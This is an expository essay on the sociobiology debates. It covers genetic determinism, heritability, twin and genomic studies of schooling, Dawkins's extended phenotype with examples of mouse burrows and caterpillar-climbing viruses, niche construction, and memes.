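| Claim | Wilson and Dawkins | Their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Genes produce a trait whatever the environment | Denied it | Denied it, and thought the other side's language implied it |
| Genetic differences explain why people behave differently | Wilson suggested it for many traits; Dawkins needed it only for the past, when a trait was evolving | Accepted some genetic influence on behaviour, but not the particular genes Wilson proposed |
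| People can't change traits that evolved | Denied it, though Wilson expected some traits to be stubborn | Denied it, and feared that readers would conclude it |
| A biological origin justifies a social arrangement | Denied it | Said that the theories were used in this way, whatever their authors intended |

Hardly anyone has defended the claim in the top row, though each side found something like it, or its opposite, in the other's writing. Wilson (1976) said that his critics' vision of society could be justified only if human social behaviour were "infinitely malleable", and that they thought such behaviour was entirely learned. But the critics had written that they did not deny "genetic components to human behavior". They suspected that the biological universals lay more in eating, excreting and sleeping than in variable habits such as warfare.

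The charge about justification is harder to assess. In their 1975 letter, the critics summed up Wilson's reasoning as "what exists is adaptive, what is adaptive is good, therefore what exists is good". But they also complained that he dismissed social unrest as maladaptive and called people's hostility to outsiders crude and primitive, so he evidently didn't think everything that exists is good. In his reply, Wilson quoted his own article in *The New York Times Magazine*, in which he warned against the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of concluding that "what is, should be". He wrote that a tendency to make war might be in our genes because it once helped our ancestors, but that it could now lead to "global suicide".

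In *Sociobiology*, Allen, Beckwith and colleagues (1976) shifted the argument from the motives of the people who proposed determinist theories to how the theories served to legitimise institutions. Wilson couldn't refute this by explaining what he had meant, because it is a claim about a book's effects on its readers. The critics' main evidence was the history of earlier theories, which gives scientists a reason to be careful in what they write about human nature but doesn't show whether Wilson's hypotheses were true. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, some of the critics complained that a philosopher's hostile review of Wilson's *On Human Nature* had neglected the social and political questions "at the heart of the sociobiology controversy".

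### Norms of reaction

Biologists can make the vague question of whether genes determine a trait more precise by raising a single genotype in several environments and recording the trait in each. The resulting list or graph is the genotype's norm of reaction, a term the German zoologist Richard Woltereck introduced in 1909. If genes fixed the trait whatever the environment, the graph would be a flat line.

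Suppose that a botanist has two strains of a grass, M and N, and can grow as many identical plants of each as she likes from cuttings. She plants equal numbers of both in a dry field and a wet one. Their average heights in centimetres are:

| | Dry field | Wet field | Both fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain M | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| Strain N | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Both strains | 50 | 80 | 65 |

Strain N is taller than strain M in a dry field, but M is taller in a wet one. A botanist who had only the dry field might say that N had alleles "for" tallness, and she would be right about that field. But she couldn't predict from it which strain would be taller after a wet spring.

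A well-known experiment on rats shows how much the environment can matter for behaviour. In 1958 Roderick Cooper and John Zubek used two strains, one bred for doing well in mazes and one for doing badly. They raised young rats of both strains in bare cages or in cages with ramps, tunnels and other objects. They then counted the rats' errors in a series of mazes and compared the results with those of rats from ordinary laboratory cages.

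| Average errors | "Bright" strain | "Dull" strain |
|---|---|---|
| Bare cages | 170 | 170 |
| Ordinary cages | 117 | 164 |
| Enriched cages | 111 | 120 |

The difference between the strains was genetic, because the breeders had produced it by selection. It was large in ordinary cages but disappeared in the bare cages and nearly disappeared in the enriched ones. Unlike with the grass, the ranking never reversed, but anyone who had seen only the ordinary cages would have badly underestimated how well the dull strain could do.

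Not all traits are so flexible. Almost everyone develops five fingers on each hand in almost any environment where a human embryo can survive. Researchers have to discover the norm of reaction for each trait, and for human behaviour it is mostly unknown, because they can't raise hundreds of copies of one person in different homes. In *An age-old question*, a review of a book by the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, McCrory (2026) observes that attempts to understand how genes and environment combine rarely give a satisfactory or quantitative answer.

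### What heritability measures

Researchers who study people usually estimate heritability instead. It is the share of the variation in a trait, in a particular population, that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the botanist's dry field, each strain's average is 10 cm from the field's average, so the genetic variance is 10² = 100. If pests and small differences in the soil add a variance of 25, heritability is 100 / 125 = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.8 in the wet field.

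Plants in the wet field are 30 cm taller on average, entirely because of water, since both fields contain the same mixture of strains. Water can therefore make a large difference to the height of this grass even though heritability is 80 per cent. Lewontin made a similar argument in 1970 against the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had suggested that genes were partly responsible for the difference in average IQ scores between black and white Americans. Even if heritability is high within each group, we can't infer from it why the groups differ.

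If the botanist treats both fields as one population, the heritability of height falls to zero, because the two strains both average 65 cm overall. Strain still makes a 20 cm difference in each field, but in opposite directions, so the differences cancel out. Lewontin argued in 1974 that such calculations analyse variation in one population under one set of conditions, and that biologists shouldn't mistake them for an analysis of causes.

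Heritability can be low for traits that depend heavily on genes. Nearly all the variation in how many legs people have comes from accidents and surgery, so its heritability is close to zero, even though legs can't develop without genes. Highly heritable traits can still change. Within a population, about 80 per cent of the variation in height is associated with genetic differences, but South Korean women born in 1996 were about 20 cm taller than those born a century earlier.

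Heritability is more useful to breeders. If young birds inherit half of their parents' extra weight, for example, the narrow-sense heritability of weight is 0.5. This measure includes only the effects of alleles that add up, not effects that depend on particular combinations, which sexual reproduction breaks up. Breeders can use it to predict the result of selection, as long as conditions stay much the same.

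### Whether evolved traits can be changed

According to Dixon's *Life With Selfish Genes*, Rose thought that if Dawkins was right, women shouldn't blame their partners for infidelity. Gould had argued similarly that if we are programmed to be what we are, our traits are "ineluctable", or inescapable.

Dawkins answered both men in the second chapter of *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). In a passage reproduced in Stewart-Williams's *Top 12 Richard Dawkins Quotes*, he pointed out that a determinist already thinks past physical causes settle every action, whether or not some of those causes are genes. He asked why people should think genetic causes "any more ineluctable, or blame-absolving" than environmental ones.

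Dawkins gave the example of a child who is bad at mathematics. If the cause is poor teaching, people assume that better teaching next year will help, but if they hear that the cause is genetic, they tend to despair. Dawkins argued that this is a mistake, because both genetic and environmental influences can be easy or hard to reverse. Children with the inherited disease phenylketonuria, for example, can't break down one of the amino acids in ordinary food, and without treatment most develop severe intellectual disabilities. A special diet from soon after birth largely prevents this, even though their alleles stay the same. By contrast, deafness caused by a mother's rubella early in pregnancy is environmental but usually permanent.

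His reply rebuts the general claim that genetic effects are inescapable. It doesn't establish whether any particular human tendency is more like phenylketonuria or more like having five fingers, and Wilson's critics were worried about particular tendencies. In the magazine article he quoted in his own defence, Wilson had also guessed that men would continue to predominate in politics, business and science even if both sexes had identical education and equal access to every profession. He allowed that "genetic biases can be trespassed", but his guess was still a prediction about how people would behave in a society nobody had observed.

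In *Vaulting Ambition* (1985), the philosopher Philip Kitcher reconstructed an argument in sociobiology that he called "Wilson's ladder". The first step is to argue that a common behaviour would maximise people's fitness. The next steps are to infer that natural selection made it common, then that people differ genetically from ancestors who lacked it, and finally that it would be hard to change by altering society. Kitcher had little interest in the charge that sociobiologists thought genes fixed behaviour in every environment, since they plainly didn't think so.

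Kitcher thought that the early steps often relied on weak evidence, since people may also learn to do what is good for them. But the last step fails even when the others succeed. Suppose that strain M once filled a dry valley, and that N replaced it because taller plants did better there. Selection explains the height of the N plants, and they differ genetically from the shorter plants they replaced. Yet a wet year would make them 10 cm taller. We need the norm of reaction to predict their height in a new environment, and a history of selection in the old environment doesn't supply it.

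Kitcher also argued that scientists need stronger evidence for a claim when people would suffer if it were false. The rule is reasonable, but it applies to environmental explanations too. In the mid-twentieth century, many psychiatrists blamed autism on cold mothers, and families suffered as a result. In 1977 Susan Folstein and Michael Rutter studied 21 pairs of twins in which at least one twin was autistic. Both twins were autistic in four of the 11 identical pairs and in none of the 10 fraternal pairs, which suggested that genes were important.

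### Genes and behaviour in recent studies

Twin studies remain the best-known evidence for genetic influence on behaviour. Identical twins have nearly the same DNA, while fraternal twins are related by one half, like other full siblings. If the correlation for some trait is 0.7 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins, the simplest method doubles the difference and gives a heritability of 0.6. In 2015 Tinca Polderman, Danielle Posthuma and their colleagues combined nearly all the twin studies of the previous fifty years, covering about 17,800 traits, and found an average heritability of 49 per cent. The twin evidence supports the 1975 critics' concession that behaviour has genetic components.

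The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. Geneticists can now avoid this assumption by studying people who aren't close relatives. Some pairs of strangers share slightly more alleles than others, and researchers can estimate a trait's heritability from how much more alike those pairs are in the trait. In 2025 Pierrick Wainschtein, Loic Yengo and their colleagues did this with the whole genomes of 347,630 people in UK Biobank, a large health study. Across 34 traits and diseases, they recovered on average about 88 per cent of the heritability they estimated from relatives.

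That average hides large differences between traits. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* compares the two methods for height and for body mass index, which is weight relative to height. For height, the estimates are close, at about 0.7 from whole genomes and 0.8 from twins. For body mass index, they are about 0.3 and 0.7. One explanation in the paper is that combinations of alleles have a large effect on body mass. Identical twins share these combinations, but the genome method counts only effects that add up. Another possibility is that identical twins eat and live more alike than fraternal twins do. Eating habits affect body mass, so the gap is a reason for caution about estimates for behaviour that rest on twins alone.

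Education is the clearest example of how a genetic association can mislead. In 2022 Aysu Okbay, Alexander Young and their colleagues compared DNA and years of schooling in about three million people. They combined many tiny associations between genetic variants and schooling into a score for each person, called a polygenic index, which accounted for 12 to 16 per cent of the variation in schooling. But the index reflects more than the effects of a person's own alleles. Parents with high scores tend to have more education, and may pass on books, money and expectations as well as DNA.

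Researchers can separate these influences because each child receives one of a parent's two alleles at random. When Okbay and colleagues took the parents' scores into account, the association with schooling fell by about half. The share of variation an influence accounts for is proportional to the square of its size, so people's own alleles would directly account for only about a quarter as much, or 3 to 4 per cent. In another study published in 2022, Laurence Howe and colleagues compared 178,086 siblings with one another. Genetic associations with schooling, cognitive ability, depressive symptoms and smoking were weaker between siblings than in the population as a whole.

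Augustine Kong and his colleagues had tested the influence of parents more directly in a 2018 study of 21,637 Icelanders. They calculated a score from the alleles that parents carried but did not pass on. These alleles can't affect a child from inside the child's body, yet their association with the child's schooling was about 30 per cent as strong as that of the alleles the child inherited. Some of this association probably reflects upbringing, and some may arise because people tend to have children with partners of similar education.

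Even a genetic effect found by comparing siblings can depend on society. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refuses to send red-haired children to school. Alleles for red hair would lower reading scores there, and a comparison of siblings would correctly identify them as a cause, but the remedy would be to let the children into school.

Estimates also depend on who takes part. Only about one in twenty people invited to join UK Biobank did so, and they were healthier and better educated than average. *Representation in genetic studies affects inference about genetic architecture* compares UK Biobank results for 14 traits with those from All of Us, an American database, and reports that summaries of genetic influence differ between the two. None of the traits was behavioural, but estimates for schooling might be at least as sensitive to who volunteers.

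The accusation of determinism has outlasted the original dispute. The historian Nathaniel Comfort revived it in *Genetic determinism rides again* (2018), a review in *Nature* that criticised a psychologist's claims about genes and behaviour. In 2022 a biologist on Twitter called *The Selfish Gene* the most damaging popular science book of all time. Jerry Coyne, who had been Lewontin's doctoral student and greatly admired him, wrote that the claim astonished him in *Did The Selfish Gene damage public understanding of biology?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2022).

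In *Dawkins's leap of faith*, a Prospect interview for the book's fiftieth anniversary, Dawkins says that Rose "saw everything through the lens of left-wing politics". He also dismisses critics who think that genomics has overturned his view, saying that it "has nothing to do with it". That is too sweeping, because much of the evidence for selfish genetic elements comes from genomes. But he would be right to say it about the studies of schooling, which measure how people differ now. Selection often removes such differences by spreading one allele to everybody. Thirst is clearly an evolved trait, for example, but an allele that makes all of us thirsty adds nothing to its heritability. Selection may also never have favoured an allele that is associated with an extra month of school.

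## The extended phenotype and where an organism ends

An allele that leads to an extra month of schooling does so through a brain, a family and a classroom, so some of its effects lie well outside the body that carries it. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins argued that natural selection can shape effects outside the body just as it shapes legs and eyes, and that biologists should count effects shaped this way as part of the gene's phenotype.

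### From a protein to another animal

The argument for the extended phenotype builds a chain of causes one link at a time. Genes directly affect little besides the making of RNA and proteins. A change in a protein may alter how cells grow, and so alter the body. If it alters the nervous system, behaviour may change too. Biologists already talk about genes for behaviour, despite the many steps from gene to behaviour.

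Behaviour can in turn change objects. Many caddis larvae, which live on stream beds, build a tube of small stones held together with silk. Suppose that larvae with one allele choose darker stones, and that trout overlook dark tubes more often. The allele will then spread because of the colour of the stones. If the larva had grown a dark shell from its own cells, everyone would call the colour part of its phenotype, and Dawkins saw no reason to treat the stones differently. In a passage reproduced on a web page also called *The Extended Phenotype*, he says that we should think of a gene's phenotypic effects as "all the effects that it has on the world".

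A beaver's genes can have effects even further from its body, since the pond behind its dam may be hundreds of metres across. Genes can also affect the body of another organism. Some snails infected with parasitic flukes have unusually thick shells. A thick shell protects a snail but takes resources it could have used for breeding, so the snail's own alleles do best with a shell of intermediate thickness. The fluke's genes aren't passed on through the snail's eggs, so they may gain from a safer snail even if it breeds less. Dawkins suggested that the extra thickness could be a phenotype of genes in the fluke. A parasite can also influence its host from outside the host's body, as a young cuckoo does when its appearance and calls affect the behaviour of the bird that feeds it.

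Dawkins's "central theorem of the extended phenotype" states that an animal's behaviour tends to help the genes "for" that behaviour survive, whichever body those genes are in. For example, if snails with one strain of fluke crawl into the open more than snails with another, the genes responsible are in the flukes, and we should expect the crawling to benefit the flukes.

The theorem includes the word "tends" partly because a host's genes also affect its behaviour, and selection favours host alleles that resist. In *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, Dawkins imagines a research centre that opens in 2032, where geneticists study host behaviour as a phenotype of parasite genes. They combine the effects of genes from different organisms on one trait, as ordinary geneticists combine the effects of many genes in one animal. He presents this as a new perspective on familiar facts and again compares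 it to the Necker cube. But it also suggests experiments, because altering a gene in one organism should sometimes alter an object or another organism.

### The genetics of a burrow

Burrows suit this kind of experiment because researchers can measure them almost as precisely as bones. Oldfield mice, which live in the south-eastern United States, dig a long entrance tunnel to a nest. They also dig an escape tunnel that stops just below the surface, for use if a snake comes in. Their close relatives, deer mice, dig short burrows without an escape tunnel. In 2013 the biologists Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra crossed the two species and reported the results in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*.

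The researchers left each mouse for about 46 hours in an enclosure with 700 kg of packed sand, then removed the mouse and cast its burrow. Even mice raised in cages that had never dug before made the burrow typical of their species. The hybrids all dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as those of oldfield mice.

The researchers then mated the hybrids with deer mice, producing 272 offspring. Each had an even chance of inheriting an allele from the oldfield grandfather at any one place on the chromosomes. Thirty-six, about one in eight, dug entrance tunnels as long as an oldfield mouse's. We would expect this proportion if a long tunnel required oldfield alleles at three separate places, since ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. Forty-six per cent dug an escape tunnel, which is close to the half we would expect from a single gene.

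When Weber and colleagues compared the animals' DNA, they found three regions associated with the length of the entrance tunnel and a fourth associated with the escape tunnel. Each of the first three added about 3 cm. Together they accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation in length, although the researchers estimated that at most about 24 per cent was genetic. A region can contain many genes, so the study doesn't show that just three genes control the tunnel's length.

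Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, bred one of these regions into deer mice. Mice with one oldfield copy dug burrows that averaged 13.6 cm, compared with 11.0 cm for siblings without it. The researchers also filmed mice digging in a transparent tube. The oldfield copy raised the share of digging movements that were hind-leg kicks, which throw loose sand backwards, from about 4 to 8 per cent. It had no detectable effect on how soon the mice started to dig or how long they dug.

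Oldfield mice start digging sooner and dig for longer than deer mice, but other parts of the genome must explain that. An allele can therefore lengthen a burrow without giving the mouse a stronger urge to dig or a desire for a long burrow. Neither study measured whether longer burrows helped the alleles to spread. In the 2013 study, all four oldfield alleles made the burrow longer or more complex, which is only indirect evidence of selection in that direction.

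### A virus that makes caterpillars climb

Healthy gypsy moth caterpillars climb trees at night to eat leaves, and by day they hide from birds in bark crevices or in the soil. Caterpillars infected with a baculovirus climb to the top of the tree shortly before they die. Their bodies then liquefy and release millions of virus particles, which rain helps to spread. In *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype* (2011), Hoover, Grove and colleagues traced the climbing to a viral gene called *egt*. The gene encodes an enzyme that inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone by attaching a sugar to it.

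The researchers infected caterpillars with one of six versions of the virus. Two were natural strains with a working *egt* gene. In two others, the researchers had disrupted *egt* by inserting a different gene into it, and in the last two they had put a working copy of *egt* back. Another group received no virus. Each caterpillar lived in a tall plastic bottle with food at the bottom and a mesh to climb on.

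Caterpillars infected with the natural viruses died high in the bottle. Those infected with viruses whose *egt* gene had been disrupted behaved the same way until late in the infection, when they returned to the bottom and died there. When the researchers restored the gene, the caterpillars again died high in the bottle, so accidental damage to another part of the virus is unlikely to explain the difference. This is some of the clearest evidence that a gene in one organism can affect the behaviour of another.

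The result doesn't hold for all baculoviruses. Ros, van Houte and colleagues (2015), in *Baculovirus-induced tree-top disease*, found that removing *egt* from a different virus did not change where infected cabbage loopers and beet armyworms died. They suggested that *egt* may affect climbing in gypsy moths only indirectly, through its effect on moulting.

*egt* may also have spread for another reason. Caterpillars stop eating when they moult, so a virus that prevents moulting gets a larger host in which to multiply. In experiments with a related virus, caterpillars produced fewer virus particles when *egt* was missing. Climbing might then be a useful side effect. To show that selection favoured the gene partly because of climbing, researchers would need to compare how many new caterpillars become infected from bodies at different heights.

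In a 2025 study, Keizo Takasuka and his colleagues described a more elaborate kind of manipulation, between ants. They watched young queens of two parasitic species enter the nests of other ants and spray the resident queen with fluid, probably formic acid. The workers then killed the resident queen, their own mother and only source of new sisters, and raised the intruder's young. This fits the central theorem well, although nobody has yet identified the intruder's genes for spraying in the way that Hoover and colleagues identified *egt*.

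### What a manipulated host wants

These cases make it hard to think of a body as the vehicle of the genes inside it. A dying caterpillar carries both its own alleles and the virus's genes. It will never become a moth, so climbing can't help its own alleles through offspring, but it can help the virus. If a vehicle is whatever works to preserve the genes it houses, the caterpillar has become a vehicle for genes that didn't build it. Okasha's condition of unity of purpose also fails, because the caterpillar's gut and legs evolved to keep it alive, while its last climb spreads a disease.

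A virus has no goals for the caterpillar to serve, because it has no mechanisms that steer it towards anything in varied circumstances. If anything here has a goal, it is the caterpillar. Penn State, where Hoover works, notes that *egt* keeps the caterpillar in a feeding state. Healthy caterpillars climb to feed, so the infected one may go on looking for leaves when it would otherwise have come down. Hoover and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that the lower hormone level leaves the insect well enough to keep seeking foliage.

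Experiments with other caterpillars suggest a different answer, that infected caterpillars climb because they seem to be steering towards light, which in a forest usually leads upwards. In 2014 Stineke van Houte and her colleagues found that beet armyworms infected with a baculovirus moved towards light before they died, whereas the movements of healthy ones didn't depend on light. In 2022 Xiaoming Liu and colleagues found that infected cotton bollworms died higher up when the researchers put the lamp higher, and that disabling genes involved in vision reduced the climbing. Selection on the virus may have favoured height, but the caterpillar need not be seeking height, and it certainly isn't seeking to infect other caterpillars.

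Parasites can also change behaviour by removing a motive. National Geographic's *Liquefying virus uses one gene to make caterpillars climb* describes a fluke that removes a snail's fear of bright light. The snail moves into the open, where birds eat it and the fluke reaches its next host. This explanation requires only that the snail stop avoiding open places, not that it want to be eaten.

In other cases, what the host wants may hardly matter. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws onto a leaf, then grows out of its body. In 2017, Maridel Fredericksen, David Hughes and their colleagues found fungal cells around muscles throughout the ants' bodies but none in the brain. The fungus might still affect the brain with chemicals. But if it directly makes the jaw muscles contract, the bite is less like an action of the ant than like the movement of a rat's paw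 when an experimenter pushes it onto a lever.

A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick probably has the same motives as any other parent. In 1998 Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced cuckoo chicks with single blackbird or thrush chicks of similar size, and the warblers brought them less food than they brought cuckoos. When the researchers played recordings of a cuckoo's begging calls beside the nest, the warblers brought as much as they would to a cuckoo. A single cuckoo's rapid calls sound like a brood of hungry warbler chicks. The cuckoo's genes benefit from a response that evolved because it benefited warblers.

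The central theorem applies equally to the caterpillar, the snail, the ant and the warbler, because it concerns only which genes benefit. Researchers can't use it to determine whether a parasite has given its host a new goal, removed an old one, deceived it or moved its muscles. For that, they have to change the light, the calls or the nerves and watch what the host does.

A goal can belong to the host even if a parasite caused it. If infection makes the caterpillar seek light, and it does so with its own eyes, brain and muscles, then the goal is the caterpillar's. It didn't choose its ordinary appetite either, which exists because of selection among its ancestors' alleles. Seeking light will harm the caterpillar, but animals can have goals that are bad for them.

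### Niche construction

Richard Lewontin had complained that biologists treated organisms as passive objects that adapt to conditions they did nothing to create. In 1988, the biologist John Odling-Smee coined the term "niche construction" for the ways organisms change the conditions under which they and others evolve. He developed the theory with Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman, and they set it out in *Niche Construction: The Neglected Process in Evolution* (2003).

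Beaver dams are a standard example in both niche construction theory and Dawkins's theory. Wells explains in *The extended phenotype(s)* that niche construction theory treats an artefact as part of the builder's environment, where it can affect selection on the builder and its descendants. Dawkins instead groups the artefact with the builder's genes. The same choice arises when a parasite affects its host's behaviour.

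*An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) lists three differences between the extended phenotype and niche construction. Dawkins asks how a dam affects the success of alleles for building it, but a dam also changes selection on other genes. For example, beavers that live in ponds may be exposed to more waterborne disease, so an allele for resistance could spread even though it has nothing to do with building. A dam may also outlast the beavers that built it, so later generations inherit the pond. Developmental systems theorists count such inherited surroundings as developmental resources, while Laland and colleagues call them "ecological inheritance" and emphasise their effect on selection.

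The third difference is that niche construction doesn't require genes for the activity. The best-studied example is dairy farming. Human babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but many adults can't. In populations that kept dairy animals, alleles that let adults digest lactose became common. People learned dairy farming from one another, and no known allele "for" dairy farming spread because of the milk. Dairy farms are therefore not an extended phenotype, although they changed which human alleles spread.

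Niche construction also includes by-products. Seabird droppings can turn island scrub into grassland, and snails in the Negev desert help make soil by eating lichens that grow inside rocks. Laland and colleagues think even a beaver's dung may matter to evolution, though this is much less obvious than for its dam.

Dawkins thought the term "niche construction" misleading because it covered both building for one's own benefit and altering the world by accident. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) reports that he wrote in a 2004 paper that the term "should be abandoned forthwith". He suggested "niche changing" for the accidental kind. One example is the release of oxygen by early photosynthetic bacteria, which eventually transformed the atmosphere. A mutant that released more oxygen would have shared it with its rivals, so the extra oxygen would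 not have given the mutant a selective advantage.

Scott-Phillips and colleagues wrote their paper as a debate between Laland and four sceptics. All five agreed that organisms change their environments and that this affects selection. The sceptics denied that changing the environment is an evolutionary process alongside natural selection, mutation, migration and chance. In their view, dairy farming altered what people ate, as a change of climate might have, and natural selection then produced the genetic change. Laland replied that organisms change their surroundings in consistent directions, using genetic or learned information, while the climate does not respond to what organisms need. He also said that biologists had once wrongly supposed that the alleles for digesting milk spread before dairy farming, and that researchers sympathetic to his approach had helped correct this.

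The sceptics answered that the standard theory fits the new facts too, and asked for a prediction that the theory could not explain. Laland had not supplied one, and the participants acknowledged that their two accounts of lactose differed more in style of explanation than in their predictions. The claim of neglect also looks exaggerated. *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry* (2022) points out that Darwin wrote a book about how earthworms are adapted to soil that they themselves have altered. Still, a biologist who thinks only about alleles for building dams could easily overlook selection for disease resistance, so the advice to look for it is useful even if it requires no new theory.

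The two approaches can also be combined. Long-lasting dams raise the question of why selection would favour building something that benefits beavers not yet born. In 2008 Laurent Lehmann modelled what he called posthumous extended phenotypes and found that selection can favour them if offspring tend to stay near where they were born. The builder's relatives then inherit the improved habitat, and Hamilton's rule applies across generations as it does among neighbours.

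### A dam, a footprint and a building

A gene's phenotype would have no limit if it included everything the gene affects. Dawkins's 2004 paper, *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended*, restricts the term "extended phenotype" to "candidate adaptations for the benefit of alleles responsible for variations in them". To qualify, an effect has to vary because of differences between alleles and has to influence how well those alleles do.

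A dam can pass this test. Suppose an allele makes a pair of beavers build a higher dam. Building it reduces the number of young they raise by 0.2, but the larger pond adds 0.5. If only the builders use the pond, they gain 0.3 young and the allele spreads. If five unrelated families share the pond equally, each gains 0.1 from it, but the builders still lose 0.2 and end up 0.1 worse off. The beavers in the valley raise more young in total, yet the allele becomes less common. The feedback therefore has to benefit carriers of the allele more than their rivals.

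A footprint is usually not part of an animal's extended phenotype. An allele that gives a gull wider feet also gives it wider footprints, but the tide washes the prints away and they don't affect which gulls breed. If foxes tracked hares by their prints in snow, an allele for fainter prints could spread because it made hares harder to track. The prints would then belong to the hare's extended phenotype because they affect the allele's spread, regardless of their shape or distance from the body.

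Dawkins excluded buildings from the extended phenotype because a building's design doesn't make its architect's alleles more or less likely to spread. This claim about people could have been false. Male bowerbirds, by contrast, build elaborate stick structures, and females choose mates partly by inspecting them, so alleles that improve a bower can spread because of it.

The test gives no single boundary for an organism, since it may include a beaver's pond but exclude the beaver's footprints. It identifies which effects selection could have shaped, but we need other evidence to know which of them the animal seeks. The zoologist Lars Wilsson played the sound of running water to captive beavers, and they piled material against the loudspeaker although there was no water to hold back. Their ancestors' alleles spread because of ponds, but these beavers were responding to a noise. An architect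 who redraws an arch twenty times until it looks right gives much better evidence of a goal, even though the arch's shape doesn't affect the success of the architect's alleles.

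## Memes and whether ideas use human minds as vehicles

Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture that spreads from mind to mind by imitation. His examples included tunes, catchphrases, fashions in clothes and ways of building arches. A new kind of arch can spread if other architects see it and copy it, even if it doesn't help its first architect pass on alleles. If memes are replicators, as genes are, selection could favour those that are good at spreading, whether or not they help the people who carry them.

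### Songs and celibate priests

In *Memes* (1976), originally the last chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins was dissatisfied with how his fellow Darwinians explained culture. They looked for a biological advantage in customs such as tribal religion, which might have held groups of hunters together. He thought they had overlooked the possibility that a custom spreads "simply because it is advantageous to itself".

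Dawkins's most persuasive example comes from a note he added in 1989. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggested that the extra words spread because the hiss of the "s" and the sharp "k" carry across a room. A child who doesn't know the song hears the extra words above the other voices and sings them next time. Nobody has to prefer the longer version or gain anything from it. Dawkins didn't test this explanation, but he proposed an experiment in which a few people would start singing "God saves our gracious Queen" to see if it spread.

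Celibacy among priests is a more serious example. An allele that made men celibate would normally die out, but priests can teach celibacy to boys who aren't their sons. Suppose a celibate priest inspires an average of 1.2 boys to become celibate priests, while a married one, who has less time for his congregation, inspires 0.8 to become married priests. The ratio of celibate to married priests then grows by half every generation (1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5).

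The arithmetic shows that a practice could spread by teaching even if selection among genes opposed it, but not that celibacy spread in this way. Catholic bishops imposed it by law, and one reason historians give is that the sons of married priests might have inherited church property. Celibacy may also limit the spread of a family's genes less than it seems to. In 2022 Alberto Micheletti, Ruth Mace and their colleagues studied 530 households in western China, where Tibetan families had often sent a young son to a monastery. Men who had a brother who was a monk had more children than other men, and parents who had a son who was a monk had more grandchildren. The researchers suggested that brothers competed less for the family's wealth when one of them became a monk.

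### Dennett, Blackmore and the self

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the idea further. Salon's *The meme hunter* (1997) quotes his slogan that a scholar is "just a library's way of making another library". The slogan resembles Patrick Bateson's joke about birds and nests, but Dennett had a serious theory that a person is a new kind of entity, created when memes furnish and restructure a human brain. According to *Thoughts as Tools*, an essay on his work, he at first found this way of thinking "unsettling, even appalling".

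The psychologist Susan Blackmore argues in *The meme's eye view* that replicators are the ultimate beneficiaries of any evolutionary process, so a new replicator brings new interests that we have to take into account. She also thinks memes build the self. In her theory, a self is a memeplex, a group of memes that spread better together than they would alone.

Blackmore argues in *The Meme Machine* (1999), as quoted by Integral World, that someone who says "I believe x" is more likely to get x copied than someone who merely says "x". People talk more about ideas they regard as their own, so these ideas spread and gather around the word "I". In *Consciousness in meme machines* (2003), she calls the resulting sense of a conscious self an illusion, meaning that it exists but isn't what it appears to be.

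Researchers could test the first step by circulating the same claim with and without "I believe" and counting how often people repeat it. The theory might explain why somebody thinks of herself as a Catholic or a jazz lover. It is less convincing about where selves come from, because a child must already distinguish herself from other people before she can use the word "I" correctly. A newborn also wants milk before it has picked up any memes. Memes could therefore explain a lot of what people believe about themselves without being the source of the self or its desires.

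### Units and copying errors

It is hard to say how much of a culture counts as one meme. Dawkins asked whether a symphony is one meme, or whether each movement, phrase or chord is. He applied the same test he had used for genes, which was to count whatever is copied as a unit. A broadcaster had used a phrase from Beethoven's Ninth Symphony as its call sign, so he considered that phrase a meme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hull and his colleagues defended memes by arguing that critics were comparing a realistic picture of culture with an idealised picture of genetics, in which genes have sharp boundaries and are all the same size.

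Memes also have no alleles, since there is no fixed place in the brain where one idea must replace another. Dawkins suggested that memes compete for time and attention instead. This reply seems reasonable, because life evolved for a very long time before paired chromosomes existed.

Copying errors are a more serious problem, since they accumulate in stories as they do in genes. If one retelling in ten introduces an error, about 35 per cent of copies are still intact after ten retellings, and about 0.5 per cent after 50. People retelling a story from memory usually make many more errors. Dawkins admitted he was on "shaky ground" here.

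One of Dawkins's answers to the problem of copying errors was to define the meme of Darwin's theory as whatever everyone who understands the theory has in common. Their differences are then, by definition, not part of the meme. This definition solves the problem only by not counting most changes as errors.

He gave a better answer in his foreword to *The Meme Machine*. In his example, each child in a line teaches the next to fold a boat from a square of paper. If one child carelessly folds a corner a little short of the centre, the next will realise that it should have gone to the centre and fold it correctly, so errors don't accumulate, as they would if each child copied a drawing of a boat. The anthropologist Dan Sperber replied in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that a chain of very similar copies isn't enough to show that memes are replicating. The second child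 sees only a sloppy fold and has to work out the instruction. Much of the accuracy comes from what the child already knows about folding and about what people are likely to intend.

### Attraction instead of copying

Sperber proposes instead that people reconstruct ideas rather than copy them. In *Cultural Attractors* (2011), he argues that *Little Red Riding Hood* has stayed recognisable through centuries of retelling because small changes tend to cancel out rather than add up until the story disappears. Human minds and circumstances are alike in ways that pull different versions towards the same forms, which he calls attractors. For example, someone who heard a version that ended with the wolf eating the girl would probably either not retell it or add a happy ending.

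Sperber offers this as a guess, and the story's history fits it fairly well. Charles Perrault's 1697 version ends with the wolf eating Little Red Riding Hood, and it survives because printers reproduce it word for word. Most people now know a version with a rescue, like the one the Brothers Grimm published in 1812.

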